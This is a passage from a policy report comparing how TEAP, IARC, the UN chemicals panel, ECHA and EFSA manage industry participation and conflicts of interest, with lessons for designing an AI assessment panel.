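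This comparison weakens the case for a separate forum, because the 1979 studies consulted industry much as a forum would and got far too pessimistic answers. But the comparison is imperfect, because the United States had already banned most CFC aerosols, the easiest use to replace, and technology improved during the 1980s. The Academy's committee also had a few industry members, so putting company experts on a panel was not enough by itself.

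Electronics cleaning shows what the engineers contributed. Manufacturers used CFC solvents to remove the residue that soldering leaves on circuit boards. In 1988 Andersen, then at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), formed a working group of military officials, defence contractors and commercial manufacturers, according to GlobalSpec. The EPA, the Defense Department and the electronics trade association IPC then sponsored joint tests of ways to use less CFC. A naval laboratory was one of the test sites. IPC (1989) published the first results.

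An outside chemist could have proposed another solvent, but manufacturers knew which components would survive it, and the military knew how reliable the finished boards had to be. Andersen also chaired a Defense Department committee that could approve substitutes, so test results could quickly change what contractors were allowed to do.

Competitors shared what they learned. AT&T, IBM, Hitachi, Toshiba and others belonged to an industry cooperative whose technical committee produced a manual with the EPA (its members included Groshart, Bohnert and colleagues). In 1993 the Low-Residue Soldering Task Force brought together companies, the military and government laboratories to test a soldering method that leaves little residue. If it worked, circuit boards would not need cleaning, and manufacturers could stop looking for a better solvent. People who run a production line are more likely than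 outsiders to notice that a step is unnecessary.

Much of this testing took place outside TEAP, in alliances that Andersen and other members helped to organise. Companies can do such work without a seat on a panel, but the committees allowed the results to go directly into the advice governments received.

Halons, the gases in some fire extinguishers, are a second example. Gareau (2010) recounts in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* that the halon committee at first could not agree on a full phase-out and proposed a 60 percent cut. Yet industrialised countries ended production by about 1993, before chemical substitutes were fully on the market. Only a small fraction of the halon people bought was ever used to put out fires, so cutting unnecessary releases and managing existing stocks could replace new production. Gary Taylor, who co-chaired the halon committee, also led fire-protection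 bodies with the power to stop the use of halon in testing and training. The committee's first estimate was too cautious, which fits Parson's view that TEAP's judgments were usually accurate or somewhat conservative.

### Why companies helped

Parson attributes the engineers' candour mainly to their employers' interests. The 1987 treaty already required a 50 percent cut in CFCs, and governments were likely to demand deeper cuts. Companies that used CFCs needed replacements quickly, and a committee protected from antitrust law could bring together more expertise than even the largest of them had. Companies faced no such pressure in 1979, and DuPont and ICI, two of the largest CFC producers, stopped their research on substitutes in 1981.

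The organisers chose committee members whose expertise overlapped but whose interests differed. A company selling a substitute wanted a fast transition, while a company that would have to buy it wanted to avoid unnecessary expense. Each knew enough to challenge the other's claims. This arrangement resembles Krishna and Morgan's case of two informed experts with opposite biases.

Negotiators distrusted CFC producers after years of obstruction, and according to TEAP's history, the producers' employees could not join the panel or its committees in 1989 and 1990. Gareau believes they could join the committees, but the panel's own records are probably more reliable. The first assessment, which found that a 95 percent cut was feasible, therefore included the users of CFCs but excluded the producers. TEAP admitted the producers once they supported further cuts and had turned to developing alternatives.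 This weakens the usual argument from the ozone case, because the companies with the most to lose joined only after their interests had changed.

Gareau reports that the largest producers earned up to ten times as much from HCFCs, a group of substitutes, as they had from CFCs. HCFCs also damage the ozone layer, though much less, and in 1990 governments agreed only to a non-binding plan to end their use by 2040. Industry members may have made TEAP too favourable to chemicals their companies could sell. Parson thinks that the mix of interests on each committee limited this bias, but nobody can test this by rerunning the assessments without those members.

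TEAP's history offers evidence of its integrity. With one exception, the panel had never recommended a larger exemption from the treaty's controls than a government requested or than governments eventually granted. This shows the panel was no more lenient than the governments it advised, but both could have been too lenient.

### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil before planting. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, almost 40 percent of the world total, and about half of that was used for Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. After governments added methyl bromide to the treaty in 1992, TEAP set up a committee that included producers of the chemical from the start.

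This time the producers had no substitutes to sell, and many users also wanted to keep the chemical. Both groups pressed the committee to report that no alternatives existed, and both attacked its 1994 report. Accusations of bad faith were common. Parson's book, which Gareau quotes at length, records that the panel's leaders now met the obstruction they had expected from CFC producers but had not experienced once those producers joined.

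Industry members made agreement much harder, but the committee still reached conclusions that the producers disliked. In 1994 it found that more than 90 percent of existing use had an alternative. In 1995 most members thought a 50 percent cut by 2001 was feasible, while some thought users could stop completely and others thought they could cut only a few percent. By 1998 the committee had identified alternatives for 95 percent of uses.

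Producers and growers had more success with governments. In 1997 industrialised countries agreed to end most use of methyl bromide by 2005, but allowed exemptions for "critical uses". CFCs could be exempted only for uses that were necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, a government could argue that losing the chemical would cause a "significant market disruption", and it decided for itself whether that was true. Governments had also not agreed how to judge whether an alternative was affordable. The United States supported its requests with an economic study that the California Strawberry Commission had helped to fund.

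Sixteen countries received exemptions for 16,050 tonnes in 2005, of which about 9,500 went to the United States, according to the Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group. For 2006 the United States asked for 37 percent of its 1991 consumption. The technical panel could justify only 27 percent, and US officials called its conclusions "arbitrary" (Pesticide Action Network). Governments settled on 8,075 tonnes, or about 32 percent, halfway between the two. An observer from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, praised the panel for standing its ground. The process therefore failed mainly in the exemption rules and in the bargaining after the advice, although the committee's divisions made that advice easier to attack.

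The committee's membership remained in dispute. The Ozone Secretariat's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) lists the affiliations of all 39 members. None worked for a producer. Two worked for fumigation companies, and a third represented a Japanese fumigation association listed as a non-governmental organisation. Seven were consultants, whose clients were not shown. Five worked for the US government, which was asking for by far the largest exemptions. A ban on company employees would have missed most of these possible conflicts. TEAP's history reports that the panel's code of conduct was harder to enforce for government employees and their paid consultants than for people from industry.

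### The rules on conduct and disclosure

TEAP had had a code of conduct since 1996. By 2004, members of the methyl bromide committee had to fill in a second declaration of interests before they assessed requests for exemptions. Members had to withdraw from all discussion of a request if they had helped to prepare it or had a financial or professional interest in the result. The committee's chairs kept the forms, so outsiders could not check whether the chairs applied the rule. Governments reviewed the committee that year and changed its procedures, including by sending requests to subgroups of appointed members (Ozone Secretariat's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*).

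The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* sets out the current rules, which date from 2012. Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from an employer or government. Current representatives of governments that are party to the treaty cannot serve. Members must declare their interests each year, including who pays for their participation, and report important changes within 30 days. The Ozone Secretariat publishes these declarations online, while the IPCC keeps its authors' disclosure forms confidential.

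Members can withhold a fact that is commercially confidential or affects national security, but they must disclose that they are doing so and stay out of all discussions and decisions on the subject. This rule could be useful for AI because it would prevent a developer's employee from using a trade secret to influence a conclusion without disclosing the interest behind it. Members with a conflict may also be excluded only from the decision and still join the discussion. Even those who withdraw completely can answer questions at the committee's request.

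Enforcement still depends heavily on colleagues. If consultation cannot settle a dispute over a TEAP member, only a three-quarters majority of the other members can impose recusal. On a panel of 20, five votes could block it. As at the IPCC, strong opinions and expired interests do not count as conflicts. Outsiders can present information, but they cannot attend as observers or see drafts without permission. Closed meetings probably help competitors speak openly, but the public cannot see whether those competitors challenge each other.

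TEAP's *MBTOC Interim CUN Recommendations* (2024) shows that the methyl bromide committee was still assessing exemption requests that year. Better disclosure could not remove users' reasons for wanting to keep the chemical.

### Would it work with AI developers?

The CFC and methyl bromide committees had much the same structure, so their results probably differed because they worked under different conditions. AI developers meet only some of the conditions that helped with CFCs.

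AI developers' engineers have overlapping expertise, and someone who has trained a large model could often spot an implausible claim about another company's. But a competitor cannot test an unreleased model in its own laboratory, as an electronics company could test a cleaning process. Developers also share an interest in avoiding strict limits, which makes them look more like the methyl bromide producers than the mixed membership of the CFC committees. Companies that buy AI systems, such as banks and hospitals, could provide some balance, but they usually know little about how a developer built or tested its model, whereas CFC users knew first-hand the processes they needed to change.

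A developer with an effective method for detecting misuse would benefit if a committee's experts judged that all developers could adopt it, just as chemical companies benefited from the demand for CFC substitutes. Developers would gain nothing comparable from a finding that nobody can yet build a certain kind of model safely. They also have more at stake than most CFC users did. IBM could change how it cleaned circuit boards and keep selling computers, but for a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI the model is the main product. Parson found that panel members stopped sharing information when they expected a judgment to bring large gains or losses to particular companies.

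He also found that committees worked badly when their members thought they could block further controls. The CFC users took part because binding limits existed and stricter ones were likely. An AI developer that expects to defeat new rules has less reason to send its best engineers or to help find cheaper ways to comply. It is unclear whether today's AI laws create enough pressure, and the answer may differ between countries.

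TEAP's members mostly answered questions that someone could test. A manufacturer could clean a circuit board with a new process and see whether the board still worked. Alternatives to methyl bromide were harder to judge because their value depended on local growing conditions, costs and foreign competition. Some claims about AI safeguards can be tested too, since outsiders with access can measure how often a filter stops dangerous requests. Estimates of how likely a future model is to escape human control are much harder to check, so a committee of developers would have more room to let their interests affect the answer.

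The most important difference is that TEAP assessed remedies, while a separate panel assessed the hazard. An AI body could divide the work the same way, with company engineers helping to judge whether a safeguard works and what it costs, and scientists without company ties assessing how dangerous the models are. But atmospheric scientists could measure ozone loss without a chemical company's permission, so TEAP's success does not show how a panel could get evidence about unreleased AI models.

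## Graded roles in cancer reviews and the new UN chemicals panel

The ozone treaty's technical panel made company engineers full members, while a separate forum would keep them out of the scientists' meetings. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer research body, takes a middle course. It lets people with conflicts of interest attend the meeting but limits what they can do there.

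In its reviews, called Monographs, IARC judges whether a chemical, occupation or habit can cause cancer. It describes this as the first step in carcinogen risk assessment. The Monographs do not estimate how many people would fall ill at ordinary exposures, so they address a narrower question than an AI panel would.

### Members, specialists and observers

Working Group Members write the review and decide the classification. Invited Specialists have knowledge the group needs but also a conflict of interest. Under IARC's rules for participants, they join the discussions but do not chair meetings, write about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation.

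Companies, campaign groups and others can send scientists as observers. They write nothing, and they speak only if the chair lets them, usually after the members have discussed a point. They agree not to contact participants before the meeting, lobby them, send them written material or buy them meals. IARC still considers observers useful because they can help the group consider all the published evidence and scientific viewpoints. Officials from health agencies and IARC's own staff also attend but have no say in the classification.

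Everyone fills in a declaration of interests, which IARC uses to decide whether to limit a person's role. IARC (2018) applies the same test to people from universities, companies and campaign groups. At the 2015 review of five pesticides, for example, the Invited Specialist was a retired US government scientist who worked part time for an environmental group, and Monsanto sent an observer (IARC, *List of Participants*, 2015). IARC publishes the relevant interests and requires experts to hear about each other's interests at the start of a meeting.

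### One review from start to finish

Suppose a pesticide company wants to influence IARC's review of its main product. Under the current Preamble, the rulebook IARC adopted in 2019, anyone can nominate a substance, so the company could propose other substances for IARC to review first. An advisory group then recommends priorities. For the 2024 group, IARC (2024) lists no Invited Specialists and two observers, both from consultancies.

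About a year before the review meeting, IARC publicly asks for data and experts. A company can submit its studies, but the Working Group normally considers only publicly available evidence, so an unpublished test counts only if the company releases it. Members therefore do not have to rely on results that outsiders cannot see, but they also cannot use whatever the company withholds.

Members write drafts before the meeting in Lyon and review each other's work. Outsiders don't get a round of written comments like the IPCC's. IARC posts the participants' names online about two months before the meeting, which lets the public point out undeclared conflicts but also lets companies see whom to lobby. In its *List of Participants* (2018), IARC asks people not to contact the participants and promises to "publicly reveal any attempt to influence the meeting".

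The meeting lasts about eight days. The company's observer can watch, and an employee with rare technical knowledge might attend as an Invited Specialist. That employee could explain how farm workers apply the pesticide and write an uncontroversial passage about its production, but only members rate the evidence.

Members rate studies of people, studies of animals and research on biological mechanisms. A published table, which DeBono (2022) reproduces, converts these ratings into a classification. Sufficient evidence in humans puts a substance in Group 1, "carcinogenic". Limited evidence in humans plus sufficient evidence in animals puts it in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic". Sufficient evidence in animals alone puts it in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic", unless there is strong evidence that the mechanism does not operate in humans, in which case it goes in Group 3, "not classifiable".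 Members aim for consensus, and the chair can poll them if they disagree.

Because the table exists before the review starts, nobody can choose a convenient rule after seeing the results. The Red Book recommended this kind of safeguard for US agencies. An expert with a stake in the outcome would have to influence a rating instead. The exception for mechanisms is an obvious target, since a single judgment can outweigh clear evidence of tumours in animals. Governments do not approve the finished text, so the company cannot ask a friendly government to change it.

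### How the roles came about

The exception for mechanisms was part of a dispute about industry influence in the early 2000s. In 2000 a Working Group moved DEHP, a chemical that softens plastics, from Group 2B to Group 3 because it concluded that the mechanism by which DEHP caused liver tumours in rats and mice did not apply to people. In 2002 Lorenzo Tomatis, who had founded the Monographs programme and later directed IARC, published an article accusing the programme of giving industry too much influence. James Huff, another former IARC scientist, made similar charges the same year.

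IARC tightened its rules over the next few years. It created the role of Invited Specialist, began to publish participants' names and relevant interests, and wrote the roles into the Preamble in 2006.

Later Working Groups changed two of the disputed classifications. In 2007, one moved butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, to Group 1 from Group 2A, where a 1998 group had left it. In 2011, another returned DEHP to Group 2B. These changes fit the charge that industry ties had made earlier groups too lenient, but the later groups also had new studies to consider, so the cases do not isolate the effect of the rules.

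A good measurement would need two groups to judge the same evidence, one with conflicted voting members and one without. The method Pham-Kanter used for US drug committees can't be applied to IARC because it does not publish individual votes.

### Industry's criticism and the scientists' defence

Criticism continued under the new roles, but it now came mostly from the other side. Critics claimed that Working Groups overlooked weaknesses in studies and that members' own biases led them to classify too many substances as carcinogenic. More than a hundred scientists examined these charges in a 2015 commentary, *IARC Monographs*, and found them unconvincing. They argued that disagreement with some classifications does not prove the process failed. Many of them had served on Working Groups, so they were partly defending their own work.

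The dispute grew after IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, a finding that EU agencies did not share. In 2017 the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, launched a campaign to change the programme. Critics also complained that the classifications mislead the public, since processed meat and tobacco are both in Group 1 although smoking is far more dangerous. The complaint is reasonable because people can misread the labels, which describe the strength of the evidence and not the size of the risk. An AI panel could avoid this confusion by reporting the two separately.

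In *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests*, Infante, Huff and their co-authors accused companies of trying to discredit IARC and cut its funding with the help of members of the US Congress. They wanted experts without conflicts of interest to settle scientific disagreements. Huff had once accused IARC of being too close to industry but was now defending it.

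Critics are right that members may favour a conclusion they have spent years defending. IARC partly addresses this by having someone uninvolved in a study write or check its summary, but the study's author may still help decide the classification.

IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) describes a growing tendency to dismiss findings that hurt stakeholders' interests, and urges IARC to defend against such attacks by fully disclosing and addressing members' conflicts of interest. Disclosure is unlikely to satisfy a company that stands to lose a major product, but observers may help more. Monsanto's observer at the 2015 meeting told the company afterwards that IARC had followed its own rules, according to emails made public through lawsuits. Monsanto still attacked the result, but its observer's account made complaints about how the meeting was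 run less convincing.

### The argument over the UN chemicals panel

The newest intergovernmental science body is the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution, which grew out of a 2022 resolution of the UN Environment Assembly. According to Geneva Environment Network's *Procedures for Addressing Conflicts of Interest* (2023), the resolution required negotiators to ensure the panel could address conflicts of interest and safeguard commercially sensitive information. These two aims clash when the sensitive information is evidence that a product causes harm.

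Schäffer, Groh and colleagues (2023), in *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste, and Pollution*, argued that people with conflicts of interest should only be observers on the new UN chemicals panel, able to watch its work and share data but never to write assessments or take part in decisions. They opposed copying the IPCC's exception, which can let a conflicted author stay if they offer a "unique contribution". One of them, David Michaels, believes that nobody can manage a conflict of interest and that only eliminating it works, according to *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology*. The same article notes that this is hard when governments encourage academics to consult for companies.

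Schäffer and colleagues also answered the claim that the panel needs companies as participants because companies have the data:

- Companies produce many of their data because the law requires it, and public databases already hold some of the results.
- Companies sometimes withhold important results. Pesticide makers failed to give EU authorities 9 of 35 studies of possible harm to the developing nervous system, and 7 of the 9 could have changed the authorities' assessments.
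- The data that companies submit are often incomplete. Of 1,932 EU registration files for chemicals sold in large volumes, only one met every requirement.
- The panel would probably rely less on toxicity tests of single chemicals than on evidence about where chemicals accumulate, how people are exposed and how much companies produce.

These points support keeping companies out of the writing, but they do not show that the panel can do without company information. The missing pesticide studies mattered because regulators had no other way to learn the results, and figures on production volumes also come largely from companies. An observer can withhold a study as easily as an author can, so the proposal determines who writes the assessment but does not ensure that the panel gets the information it needs.

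The proposal also treats campaign groups more leniently than IARC does. Schäffer and colleagues count a tie to such a group as a legitimate interest because it brings no "direct and material gain". Schäffer's co-authors included a scientist at Greenpeace's research laboratories and a member of the Center for International Environmental Law (CIEL), which was campaigning over the panel's rules. Financial ties probably deserve stricter treatment, but IARC's practice of checking everyone the same way looks easier to defend, because companies have a fair complaint if a panel limits their experts but not their opponents'.

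They describe an earlier dispute, at a 2015 UN conference on chemicals, where three industry associations objected to a report on chemicals that disrupt hormones. The associations got a footnote added to the conference report saying that some scientific groups still disputed the hormone report's methods and conclusions, although all the other participants had welcomed it. The dispute is relevant to the Oxford proposal for AI, in which Morse and colleagues would require an industry council to be unanimous before adding a footnote. That requirement is a weak safeguard when every company dislikes the same finding.

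The chemical industry's general argument for taking part is older than the UN panel. Barrow and Conrad (2005), writing from Dow Chemical and the American Chemistry Council, argued in *Assessing the Reliability and Credibility of Industry Science and Scientists* that readers should judge a study by its methods and openness, whoever paid for it. They also argued that US law does not give industry research less weight because of its funding. They wanted everyone on a review panel to disclose possible biases and conflicts of interest, and saw differing biases as a reason to balance a panel.

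Judging studies by their methods can miss bias, as standard quality checks did with the bias that Lundh and colleagues found in sponsored drug trials. The choice of quality standard can also exclude evidence. *Key Principles for the Intergovernmental Science–Policy Panel on Chemicals and Waste* warns against accepting only studies that follow set test guidelines or "good laboratory practice", a formal standard for safety testing, because this could shut out important academic research. An AI panel that accepted only results from a developer's preferred test would risk the same kind of exclusion.

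### What governments have agreed

UNEP's *Proposal for a conflict-of-interest policy for the science-policy panel* (2023) gave negotiators a draft to work from. Before the June 2024 talks, CIEL and IPEN, a network that campaigns against toxic chemicals, asked for protection from undue industry influence. There, delegates dropped a reference to potential conflicts of interest from the principle on impartiality and transparency, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 June 2024* (2024). They also argued over whether the conflict policy should refer to the World Health Organization's procedures, which IARC uses.

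Governments founded the panel in June 2025 and agreed that it would have an expert committee. Non-governmental organisations, which in UN usage include industry associations as well as campaign groups, can observe the committee. They cannot vote, join a consensus or block one, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025). This is close to what Schäffer and colleagues wanted for organisations, but it does not settle whether a company's employee could serve as an individual expert. That depends on the conflict-of-interest policy, which governments sent in draft to the panel's first session.

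IPEN's *Quick Views on the First Plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel* (2026) describes unresolved disputes over the panel's conflict-of-interest rules. One was whether experts must declare only current ties or also those from the past four years. If only current ties counted, someone who left a chemical company a month earlier would not have to declare that job. Another was whether experts could leave out conflicts they did not consider "significant and relevant". IPEN objected that the conflicts committee should make that judgment. It also wanted the rules to cover reviewers, whom the IPCC's policy leaves out.

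IPEN opposed most of the proposed protection for commercial secrets and wanted a rule that health and safety information can never be confidential. The rule makes sense for chemicals, because people need to know what might poison them, but it would be risky for AI. A detailed test of how a model helps someone build a weapon is safety information that could also help an attacker.

The first session, in February 2026, ended without agreement on the panel's rules of procedure. Governments elected a chair and most of the bureau but never formally adopted an agenda. They settled only 12 of the 50 draft rules on second reading (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026*, 2026). Much of the argument was about voting and a contested bureau seat, so the delay is not evidence that industry blocked the conflict-of-interest policy.

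Delegates from 90 member countries met informally in Bangkok that October to work on the rules of procedure, according to Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting*. By early December the resumed session had not taken place, so the conflict policy remained a draft. The panel also had no work programme, as Geneva Environment Network's *Science for Delivering the Global Framework on Chemicals* notes. No authors have started work without conflict rules, as they did on IPBES's pollinator report. But because governments decide matters of substance by consensus, a single country could hold out for weaker conflict rules. Pavoncello, Marzeddu and colleagues (2026), in *From Launch to Legacy*, consider disclosure, open selection of experts and clear recusal rules essential because industry influence in this field is often structural. A one-off check at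 appointment would miss much of that influence.

### Graded roles or a separate forum?

Members probably gain a better technical understanding from graded roles than from a separate forum, because an Invited Specialist in the room can correct mistakes before members reach a conclusion.

IARC's model could replace the part of the Oxford proposal that allows up to 12 experts with industry or civil society ties into the working groups. As Invited Specialists, they could still explain the evidence but not draft findings or block consensus.

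Graded roles do little to help a panel obtain private information. IARC's specialists discuss studies that anyone can read, and their role does not oblige them to reveal unpublished results. An AI developer's employee might also need the employer's permission to speak. A panel would still need legal powers or an access agreement to see tests of unreleased models.

The main risk is that a specialist who cannot vote can still persuade the members who can. Experiments by Cain, Sah and Loewenstein suggest that knowing about a specialist's interest would not fully protect members, and an eight-day meeting gives the specialist plenty of time to persuade them. Members could ask specialists to leave before the final discussion and would still get most of the benefit of their expertise.

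Observers would be harder to include in an AI panel. IARC can admit a company's rivals because the evidence it reviews is already public, but a developer would share much less about an unreleased model if a competitor could listen. The panel would have to close sessions about such models to other companies, perhaps with an independent observer present to check that members followed the rules.

IARC can treat Invited Specialists as an exception because many cancer researchers have no disqualifying conflict. If most people who understand the newest AI models have ties to developers, an AI panel might have only a few members without such ties, and they could depend on a much larger group of specialists. Capping the number of specialists would help, as would publishing a reason for each invitation, like the one the IPCC must give when it keeps a conflicted author.

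A forum is still the better place for companies, unions and campaign groups to argue about which risks to study and what assumptions to make. An AI panel could use one for those questions and invite a few specialists when it needs help interpreting the evidence.

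## Chemicals and food regulation in the European Union

IARC can rely only on public evidence because independent researchers have studied many of the substances it reviews. The European Union's chemicals and food agencies can rarely do this. The manufacturer of a new pesticide has usually run most of the tests on it, and EU law requires the company to submit a prescribed set of studies before selling it. An AI panel would also depend on companies for evidence, but it would probably lack the power to keep a product off the market.

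The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) both exclude employees of the companies they regulate from the committees that adopt scientific opinions. ECHA admits industry associations to committee meetings as observers. EFSA also runs a separate stakeholder forum.

### ECHA's two committees

The European Chemicals Agency's (ECHA's) Committee for Risk Assessment judges how dangerous a chemical is to people and the environment. ECHA's Committee for Socio-economic Analysis weighs the costs and benefits of restricting the chemical and looks at the alternatives. The European Commission and national governments then decide what to do. The ozone treaty similarly assigns hazards and remedies to separate panels, although ECHA's risk committee also judges whether a proposed restriction would reduce the risk.

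National governments nominate the risk committee's members, and ECHA's management board appoints them as individual scientists. According to ECHA's *Background Paper Committee for Risk Assessment* (2024), the committee has room for 60 members, two from each EU country and two each from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. In October 2024 it had 46, plus five it had chosen itself for their expertise. Members need to give the committee at least half of their working time, so workload may explain the empty seats as well as the conflict-of-interest rules do. ECHA had already proposed lowering the quorum from 60 to 50 percent of voting members because it was concerned that low attendance would delay decisions.

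ECHA's *Rules of Procedure for the Committee for Risk Assessment* (2021) bar from the committee anyone who works for a company with a direct interest in its work, or for an industry association or other interest group. Under the rules, consultants should give up their contracts with chemical companies. Members try to reach consensus, but a simple majority can adopt an opinion, and ECHA publishes the dissenters' reasons. One member therefore can't block a conclusion, whereas a single expert could in the Oxford proposal's working groups.

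### Observers, company experts and applicants

A single company cannot become a regular observer because ECHA accredits only non-profit organisations that represent a whole sector or cause at EU level (ECHA, 2011). ECHA's *Accredited Stakeholder Organisations* lists 171 of them. ECHA's *List of stakeholder organisations regarded as observers* (2020) includes five industry associations, two environmental groups, a trade union confederation and an association of chemists among the risk committee's regular observers. The socio-economic committee also hears from academic economists through two delegates from EAERE, the European association of environmental economists, who attend alongside representatives of industry and civil society (EAERE, 2025).

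Associations can bring company experts to meetings as guests. Under the code of conduct that ECHA (2008) announced, each organisation names one permanent observer, who can bring an expert on the topic under discussion. Their contributions must be scientific or technical, and ECHA forbids lobbying. The chair can close all or part of a meeting, for example to protect confidential information, and the observers must then leave.

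A company that wants to keep using a tightly controlled chemical can also present its own case. ECHA's *Observers' attendance in the authorisation application process* (2014) describes "trialogues", hearings in which the committee members who draft the opinions meet the applicant and firms that sell alternatives. Observers may speak freely at these hearings. In full committee meetings, they had been silent for two years before ECHA decided to let them comment, but only on consistency and procedure. Applicants did not attend those meetings, and ECHA thought it might be unfair to let others criticise their cases in their absence. The 2021 rules, however, allow the risk committee to admit applicants as observers when it discusses their applications.

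The trialogue seems especially useful for AI. A firm that sells a substitute has the knowledge and the commercial motive to challenge an applicant's claim that none exists, which is close to Krishna and Morgan's case of opposed experts. If a developer claimed that a safeguard was impractical, an AI panel could invite a company that sells such a safeguard to respond. A claim about how an unreleased model behaves would be harder to test this way, because no rival has access to the model.

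Another ECHA committee, made up of national government representatives, lets companies present their comments on a case and answer questions, but ECHA excludes them from the session where the committee decides. Companies can therefore help correct technical mistakes without being present for the committee's deliberations.

### ECHA's conflict rules

ECHA's *Prevention and Management of potential Conflicts of Interest* (2026) contains the conflict-of-interest rules in force since January 2026. Members must declare their current interests and most of those from the past five years, and ECHA publishes the declarations. For five years after working or consulting for a company, a member can't discuss or vote on a decision that affects that company's legal rights. ECHA refuses to appoint someone who left an important industry job within the past two years if the tie would repeatedly exclude them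 from discussions and votes.

People who own shares worth more than €10,000 in a company that makes or sells regulated chemicals also cannot be appointed. ECHA considers a complete ban on shares unworkable because almost every manufacturer uses chemicals. An AI panel could face a similar problem because so many large companies now build or sell AI, but it could still ban shares in the few developers whose models it assesses.

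A member with a conflict of interest can give evidence as a non-voting "expert witness" when nobody else has the necessary knowledge, much like IARC's Invited Specialist. ECHA also recognises that members may feel loyal to the government that nominated them, and the chair can ask them not to vote on proposals from that country.

The rules are weaker for observers. ECHA required them to declare interests in 2011 but now does not, because it considers their bias obvious. That is reasonable for a trade association, but a visiting expert or campaign group may have ties that the audience does not know about. Patient groups that took company money before testifying to US drug committees presented the same problem.

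ECHA is looking for more independent experts to address its shortage of expertise. Its *Invitation to transmit names of experts for a pool of experts* (2026) describes a pool, due to start work in 2027, whose members can help draft parts of an opinion but cannot take part in adopting it. ECHA will apply its conflict-of-interest rules to them, whereas the Oxford proposal would let some experts with industry ties help draft opinions.

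### New rules on who assesses what

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2457*, adopted on 26 November 2025, moved several tasks to ECHA, including preparing guidelines on phthalates (a group of plastic softeners) in medical devices, which a separate scientific committee had handled. The regulation also requires EFSA to look for potential disagreements with other scientific bodies early and try to resolve them. If they cannot agree, EFSA and the other body must publish a joint report explaining why, including any differences in method. If EFSA and another EU body disagree about whether a substance meets the EU's hazard criteria, the Commission can ask ECHA to prepare a classification proposal.

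EU negotiators also provisionally agreed on a new law to change ECHA's founding rules on 30 June 2026, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *Towards a stronger European Chemicals Agency (ECHA)* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would let each country nominate up to four members to each of the two committees. It would also let the committees adopt some opinions without a full discussion, including those a working group had prepared. Observers would then need access to the working groups, because most of the scientific argument would take place there.

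### EFSA and the lesson of mad cow disease

In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Ministers had spent years reassuring the public that beef was safe. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 1997 that the Commission had put the beef market ahead of public health and that British officials and scientists had too much influence over its veterinary advice.

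The EU responded by separating scientific advice from policy. The Commission first moved its scientific committees out of the departments responsible for agriculture and industry. A 2002 law then created EFSA to assess risks, while the Commission and national governments kept the power to decide what to do about them. The EU went further than the US Red Book committee, which had advised against a separate organisation.

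This reform addressed the influence of governments and officials more directly than that of companies. A body can be independent of ministers and still rely on scientists who consult for the food industry. In 2012 the chair of EFSA's management board, Diána Bánáti, resigned to take a post at the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute, a research organisation funded by food companies. The European Parliament postponed its approval of EFSA's accounts that year, partly over conflicts of interest.

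EFSA tightened its independence policy in 2017. Scientists who have been employees, consultants or advisory board members of a company with an interest in a panel's subject must wait two years before joining that panel. Private money can make up no more than 25 percent of the research budget a panel member manages. EFSA can still invite people with conflicts of interest to a hearing, where they supply information but do not draft the opinion.

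### What the forum discusses

The November 2025 forum brought together 105 people from companies, consumer and environmental groups, farming organisations and public bodies. EFSA (2025) reports that they talked mostly about how to speed up assessments without lowering safety standards. Speakers from a consumer organisation and a pesticide campaign group blamed many delays on poor applications and missing data. Those from farming and biotechnology associations wanted faster and more predictable decisions. The previous year's forum had similar themes, and its recommendations included simpler guidance documents, more expert hearings and better digital tools (EFSA, 2024).

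Neither year's summary links the forum to a change in a scientific opinion, though EFSA promised to use the main points of the 2025 meeting in its work programme and strategy. A forum about procedures may not be expected to change individual opinions, and companies have other opportunities to comment on a product. Still, EFSA's annual meeting is weak evidence that a similar forum would improve an AI body's science.

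The forum could still influence the science indirectly through guidance documents, which set out the studies applicants should run and how to present them. A change to one document can affect many later opinions. In 2025 an industry representative chaired the session on guidance, titled "Guidance documents as enabler for competitiveness". Participants asked for guidance that was easier to follow and put into practice. They also said their input was most useful in smaller groups that worked on a guidance document throughout its development.

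Simpler guidance could improve studies by removing confusion or weaken them by removing useful tests. EFSA could publish each suggestion with its response and any resulting change, much as the IPCC publishes review comments. Readers could then check whether industry's requests succeeded more often than others' and whether the changes made harmful effects easier to miss.

### Counting conflicts at EFSA

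Audits and campaigners' reports have reached different conclusions about EFSA partly because they measured different things. The European Court of Auditors examined four EU agencies in *Management of Conflict of Interest in Selected EU Agencies* (2012) and concluded that none managed conflicts adequately, though it considered the rules at EFSA and the medicines agency more developed than those at ECHA and the aviation safety agency. The auditors checked the agencies' policies and how they were applied, but did not estimate how many scientific opinions were biased.

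Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Unhappy Meal* (2013) that almost three in five of EFSA's 209 outside experts had conflicts of interest. In *Recruitment Errors* (2017), the figure was 46 percent. The group's broad definition of a conflict included direct and indirect financial ties to companies in the sectors EFSA regulates, such as consulting, research funding and work with industry-funded organisations. A tie could count even if it had little to do with the work of the expert's own panel.

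EFSA replied that an interest is not automatically a conflict, and that it judges each tie against the work the expert will do. It also argued that excluding everyone who had worked with industry would deprive it of valuable expertise, when public research programmes were encouraging such partnerships. A toxicologist who studied packaging for a food company may have nothing to gain from an opinion on animal disease. But the campaigners were reasonably concerned about narrow definitions, because a company may sell products that several panels assess, and an expert may hope for more work from it.

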